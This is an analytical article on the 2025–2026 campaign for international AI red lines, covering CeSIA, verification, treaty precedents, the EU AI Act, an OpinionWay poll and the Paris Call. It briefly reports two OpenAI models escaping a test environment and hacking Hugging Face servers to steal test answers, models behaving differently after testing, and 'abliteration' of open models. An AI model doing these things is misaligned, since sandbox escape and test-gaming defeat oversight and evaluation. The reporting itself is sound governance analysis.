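Finally, if a copy of the model turned up outside the laboratory, investigators would need records from the operator and the data centre to establish that the model had made it, rather than a thief or a careless employee. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at the organisation's December 2025 meeting in London proposed that companies providing computing power keep such records.

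The OECD article sets developers an even harder task, because they must prove in advance that a breach will not happen. It says they "probably" cannot do this for large language models, because the models' internal workings are too opaque and training them to imitate people can also teach them unsafe behaviour. A low failure rate in ordinary tests does not prove much either, because attackers search for the rare prompts that cause failures.

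The co-authors conclude that developers who cannot prove a system is safe must design a different one, just as a nuclear operator must show that a plant is safe before running it. Applied strictly, this requirement would keep most language models off the market. But in the FAQ, the organisers present red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and as compatible with continued innovation. States might accept a short list of prohibitions fairly easily but resist requiring developers to prove safety.

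Self-improvement is harder still. Participants at the London meeting noted that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit will look arbitrary. Segerie pointed to a threshold that OpenAI had set for itself. If a model produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months, the company would halt further development until it had adequate safeguards. This threshold is at least measurable, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, and a regulator who waited for several months of data would learn of the acceleration late.

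### Enforcement and its precedents

The organisers propose to enforce red lines at three levels:

- a binding treaty, so that companies cannot escape the rules by moving to a laxer country
- national regulators that license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations
- an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that develops auditing methods and checks compliance independently

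They think the network of national AI safety institutes, in which INESIA represents France, could take on part of the third job. Segerie would keep technical thresholds out of the treaty and let a technical body update them as the science changes. This would stop the treaty from going out of date, though governments would probably fight over who sat on that body.

The organisers cite three earlier agreements as evidence that such treaties are possible. Rival states agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 during the Cold War, and countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

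The Biological Weapons Convention, which the call's FAQ cites, is a weak example of a red line. In a comment under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a reader pointed out that the treaty had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union massively expanded its secret weapons programme straight after signing. Segerie replied that his team knew this and had therefore mentioned verification and enforcement in the letter, and that an "IAEA for AI" able to inspect companies would already help tremendously. He said he would see whether the FAQ could include a caveat. The 2026 version still cites the convention without one, but it adds a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, under which an inspectorate oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

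AI models, however, are harder to inspect than stockpiles, which inspectors can weigh, or the known, factory-made chemicals that the Montreal Protocol dealt with. A model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and its behaviour varies with the instructions it receives.

Segerie had already worked on the verification problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which he co-wrote with 21 others, compares four areas of joint work: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, it assesses whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

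Verification and protocols were judged the easier areas. Verification mostly means checking a country's existing claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, which need not teach a rival how to build a better model. Protocols record what all sides already know. In a Cold War parallel from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because both countries gained from avoiding an accident.

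Bucknall and colleagues also warned that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and that a country might hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool to fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would reduce the risk of backdoors.

The main difficulty for the Call is the limit on what these tools can verify. Methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage, and Bucknall and colleagues judged formal proofs about language models and complex agents to be severely underdeveloped. An inspector might therefore be able to confirm the size of a training run long before anyone can confirm that the resulting model will never help with a biological weapon. Limits on computing power could substitute for limits on behaviour, but experts at the London meeting warned that this will work less well as developers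 learn to build capable models with less computing power. They also worried that models might behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

### The United States, China and the countries in between

The London participants thought any universal red line on loss of control would require coordination between the United States and China, which they considered hard to secure. They expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, arguing that winning the AI race would benefit everyone.

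The organisers reply that even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Their best evidence is from November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement set a red line on use, but neither country had to admit inspectors or give up a commercial product, and red lines on behaviour might require both.

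The American government was openly hostile to global rules during the launch week. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Segerie answered that this did not rule out all international norms. He noted that Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and had hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. This is weak support for the Call, because Trump was offering to use AI to police biological weapons and did not offer to let anyone police American AI.

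The organisers cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as precedents for going ahead without the United States and China. Smaller states and campaigners achieved those treaties although the largest military powers refused to join. A similar AI treaty could establish a norm, but it would not cover most of the world's AI computing power. The United States controls about 75% of it, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

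Segerie co-wrote that memo with 28 others, and CeSIA's Charles Martinet was its lead drafter. It appeared two months after the Call. They argued that mid-sized economies would become dependent if they relied on American or Chinese systems and weak if they avoided them. They proposed that these countries pool computing power, researchers and data to build advanced models together, much as European countries did with aircraft at Airbus, because none could easily afford to do it alone. They projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

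Its claim about talent is more optimistic than it looks. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left long ago for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to come back.

The memo's proposal would partly address American resistance, since countries with their own advanced models would have more weight in negotiations over global rules. But Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it. This is in tension with the Call, because it would add another competitor to the race that the Call's organisers blame for weak safety standards. The memo stresses reliable AI and ethical stewardship, but does not make membership conditional on agreeing to red lines.

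## The push for binding rules in 2026

In spring 2026 CeSIA set a goal of building, over the next 18 months, the capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. It explained the plan in a job advertisement on LessWrong that began with the 2008 financial crisis. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers that a decade of innovation in banking had not made the world safer, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called his premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later several of the largest American banks failed. Banks had used their own statistical models to decide how much capital they needed, and rating agencies had collected fees from the firms whose products they rated.

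CeSIA thinks AI developers are in a similar position, since they set their own risk thresholds and test their own models. It wants workable definitions of those thresholds, evaluations that do not depend on a company's goodwill, disclosure required by law, and enough international coordination that companies can be cautious and still survive. Eighteen months from May 2026 is late 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

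### The calendar and the Delhi summit

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had suggested a timetable for 2026. In February, governments would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in Delhi. In July, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva would publish clear and verifiable red lines after consulting scientists, companies and campaigners. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a joint ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty.

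This timetable was less ambitious than the letter. The signatories had asked for an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but even if every step had succeeded, negotiations would only have been starting by then.

The first step failed. More than 80 countries sent delegations to Delhi, and their declaration set out seven "chakras", or guiding pillars, including safe and trustworthy AI. All seven relied on voluntary initiatives without legal force. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the declaration, more than any other word except "AI".

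Within days of one another, the heads of three leading AI companies had sounded more open to international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted countries to share minimum standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the possibility of an enforceable global treaty that China would also sign. These remarks are useful to campaigners but did not commit the companies to anything. CeSIA blamed the weak result partly on the American government, whose representative Michael Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, but argued that other countries could still go ahead.

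### Six workshops and six risks

Between October 2025 and spring 2026 the campaign held six workshops in five countries. The first was in New York, followed by London, Singapore, Delhi and two in Paris, at UNESCO and at Sciences Po. According to the organisers, the same six risks came up independently at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
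- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" is too strong, because the campaign was involved in all six events and its letter had already named engineered pandemics, loss of human control and the manipulation of people, including children. Participants in a workshop on red lines had probably read the letter. The claim is also hard to check because of the closed sessions. In London, for example, the discussions of unacceptable risks were closed, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

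Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on the organisers' guest list, which further limits the result. The organisers name representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, as well as researchers from AI companies in the United States and "the East". Segerie places seven of those nine at the Delhi workshop alone. Presidents Trump and Xi did, however, discuss the need for guardrails at their own summit in 2026.

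Agreeing on a list of risks is also much easier than agreeing on what to prohibit. The Future Society cautioned that the specific red lines from London were ideas with notable support and "do not represent full consensus among participants". The consensus Segerie reports from the UNESCO workshop was about the political obstacles to red lines. The workshops do show that officials from several mid-sized powers are willing to spend a day on the subject and have broadly the same concerns as the campaign.

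A seventh meeting, held in London in March 2026, may prove more useful for setting thresholds. CeSIA and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, brought together Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers to compare the risk thresholds in their safety policies and discuss harmonising them.

### Geneva and a model treaty

CeSIA spoke at a consultation for the Global Dialogue that drew more than 1,000 participants. It then analysed the 1,534 written submissions from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Safety appeared in 73% of them, and nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure. Binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies.

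People who write to the UN about governing AI are more likely than others to want it governed, so these figures are weak evidence of general opinion. CeSIA published every submission and the quotations behind its figures, so critics can check how it classified the submissions.

The Dialogue was supposed to turn this kind of support into a list of red lines. CeSIA's late-July newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, covers the submissions at some length but mentions no red lines agreed in Geneva, which CeSIA would very likely have reported. The same issue reports that China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The organization could develop its own international standards, so the campaign may have to deal with more than one forum.

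CeSIA made more progress on drafting treaty text. More than 25 experts on international governance helped the Future of Life Institute to write a model treaty for advanced AI. CeSIA's part was the prohibitions, which include autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and evading human control. The treaty partly addresses critics' complaint that the Global Call didn't specify any red lines. But no government has to negotiate from it, and readers can assemble their own version from the clauses on its website.

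### Brussels

Europe already had binding law, and CeSIA's problem there was how quickly and firmly the EU would apply it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Part of the package delayed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, mostly AI in sensitive uses. Systems in areas such as policing, justice and elections would have until December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those in regulated products such as aircraft and industrial machinery until August 2028.

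The Commission argued that companies could not easily comply because the technical standards were late. It also expected simpler rules to save businesses billions of euros and encourage innovation. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* replied that Article 41 of the AI Act already allowed the Commission to write temporary "common specifications" until the standards were ready. CeSIA also objected that providers could decide for themselves that a system was not high-risk without recording this in the EU's public database. It feared that one delay would encourage companies to ask for more.

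The point about Article 41 is good because it shows that the Commission had an alternative. But officials would have needed time to write the specifications too, and companies might have had to adapt twice. CeSIA's case had little effect. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that by May 2026 the package had French support, was on track for adoption, and still delayed the duties for high-risk systems by nearly two years.

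The delay matters less for CeSIA's main concern, general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce this. It can demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. In an open letter on 9 July, CeSIA and six other European organisations asked the Commission's president to use these powers diligently. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, also signed.

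CeSIA compared the Act unfavourably with the European safety standard for large aircraft. Any single failure that could bring down an aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the regulator's own pilots take part in test flights. CeSIA complained that independent evaluation is not compulsory for AI models and that developers judge themselves against limits they have chosen. CeSIA went too far in blaming this for the daily incidents involving AI, since many are scams and deepfakes that testing before release might not prevent.

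CeSIA now has a small part in evaluating AI risks for the EU AI Office. Segerie says that from 2026 to 2028 it belongs to a consortium evaluating the risk of harmful manipulation, along with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. CeSIA focuses on risk modelling, or working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Other groups cover other risks. Capgemini (2026), a French consulting company, announced in November that the Commission had chosen it to lead a consortium on cyber risks.

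The contract fits CeSIA's aim of evaluation that does not rely on the companies' goodwill. It also means CeSIA is working for the Commission, whose conduct it criticises in public. So far this does not seem to have softened the criticism, as CeSIA questioned in its July newsletter whether the Commission would use its powers at all.

### What the French told OpinionWay

CeSIA commissioned the polling company OpinionWay to ask French people about AI risk, and published the results in its newsletter in May 2026.

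| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accelerate AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Slow it sharply or pause it temporarily | 42% |
| Put safety, rights and ethics first | 62% |
| Put performance and innovation first | 21% |
| Worried about AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
| Worried about losing control of some AI systems | 75% |
| Support international bans on AI that threatens life or basic rights | nearly 80% |

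The article leaves out the sample size, the dates of the fieldwork and the full wording of the questions, which makes the figures hard to judge. It also doesn't break down the 50% who wanted neither to accelerate nor to slow down sharply. They may have been content with the present pace, preferred a slight slowdown or had no opinion. The published figures show only that few people wanted accelerated development, which is weaker than CeSIA's claim that it united everyone against it.

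A client can influence a poll through its choice of questions even when the pollster does the fieldwork properly. According to CeSIA, the question on bans concerned uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights, which few people would defend. A question that mentioned a drawback, such as French companies falling behind American ones, might have produced a lower figure. The poll is reasonable evidence that concern about AI is common and, as CeSIA reports, that it crosses party lines. It does not show how much people would give up for stricter rules, or whether the issue would change their vote. CeSIA's claim that France had a "democratic mandate" to act therefore goes beyond the evidence.

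### The G7 presidency

CeSIA wanted to use the poll to press the French government, which held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2026. France had promised to work towards an international consensus on AI safety, and CeSIA hoped for progress at a meeting of ministers in Paris on 29 May. It thought even the Trump administration might change its mind after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. The White House was reportedly considering whether to require developers to get government accreditation for their models before release.

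Mythos is also a useful test of the campaign's wording. One example of a red line on the Global Call's website would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, including agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But defenders need the same skill, and Anthropic worked with Mozilla to find 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser using Mythos. Anthropic would probably have complied with the red line by withholding the model from the public. OpenAI likewise restricted a hacking model to accredited defenders. Negotiators would still have to decide how many accredited users a company could have before a release counted as uncontrolled.

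France's G7 presidency did not produce the consensus France had promised. The G7 held an AI meeting at Evian, and a later French-led declaration, the Paris Call, credited that meeting with helping to prepare for cooperation. When France asked for signatures in November, Canada, Japan and the UK signed, but the first published lists did not include Germany, Italy or the United States.

### The September statement

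On 21 September 2026, during the week of the UN General Assembly, the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement that advanced AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders of more than 20 countries had joined the statement, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa, along with the president of the European Commission.

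The leaders asked companies for more transparency, safety tests before release and independent evaluations. They also proposed examining an international oversight mechanism that would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents. This mechanism resembles part of the technical body that the Global Call's organisers want, but the leaders agreed only to examine it, and the demands reported in the press do not include a list of prohibitions.

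France did not sign at launch, and neither did the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea or the UK. Le Monde Informatique rightly warned against reading a missing signature as opposition. Seven weeks later, France signed the Paris Call, which cites with approval a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that appears to be the Finnish statement. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

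### The Paris Call

Macron hosted that initiative at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero and the French group SaferAI. CeSIA is not listed. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and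 security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. It omits one company on the Canadian list, Sakana AI, without explanation.

The commitments are more specific than those of the 2025 summit, but many of them have a qualification attached.

| Who | Commitment | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks | No risk thresholds |
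| All signatories | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All signatories | Comply strictly with safety standards, with independent evaluation | Standards are those that national authorities set or recognise |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No format or deadline |
| Developers | Support outside evaluation of their models | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
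| Developers | Be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Concerns must rest on reasonable grounds |

The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents, including failures to control AI systems. At least two of them had been involved in such an incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test.

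The qualification about shutdown could matter a great deal because Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish some models that anyone can download. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the downloaded copies. The developers acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", in which someone edits an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promise no particular remedy.

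CeSIA objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and the text indeed creates no penalties or inspectorate. Stanciuc also pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk, which are central to CeSIA's campaign. The promise of strict compliance requires little of a company in a country whose authorities have not set any standards. The place of verification is also uncertain, because the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out.

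Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. In February, CeSIA's newsletter noted that Anthropic, under pressure from competitors, had abandoned its pledge never to train or release a model without sufficient safety measures. Nothing in the Paris Call would prevent another signatory from doing the same.

A voluntary declaration still has reasonable arguments in its favor. Three leading American companies signed even though their government did not, and a treaty would have taken years to get that far. Governments cannot enforce a common threshold without common ways of measuring risk, which the signatories have promised to develop. The Global Call itself asks governments to build on companies' voluntary commitments. Macron, who had told the 2025 summit that France would accelerate, now spoke of "real risks to our collective security" and signed a text that mentions loss of control.

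The Paris Call would be a useful first step if governments later made its promises binding. It contains no timetable for this, so CeSIA's objection is the stronger argument for now.

### The deadline in December

The Paris Call also shows how far diplomacy had got by November. It lists the work it builds on, including the companies' Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, but no General Assembly resolution on red lines and no treaty talks.

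In early December, less than four weeks remained before the Global Call's deadline. Governments will not negotiate an agreement with robust enforcement in that time. A resolution or ministerial statement that only opened negotiations was still possible in theory, but the leaders behind the two autumn declarations had not committed to either. The next opportunities come after the deadline. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in 2027 and wants to return to governance, and the British government hopes to take international AI standards to that year's G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).
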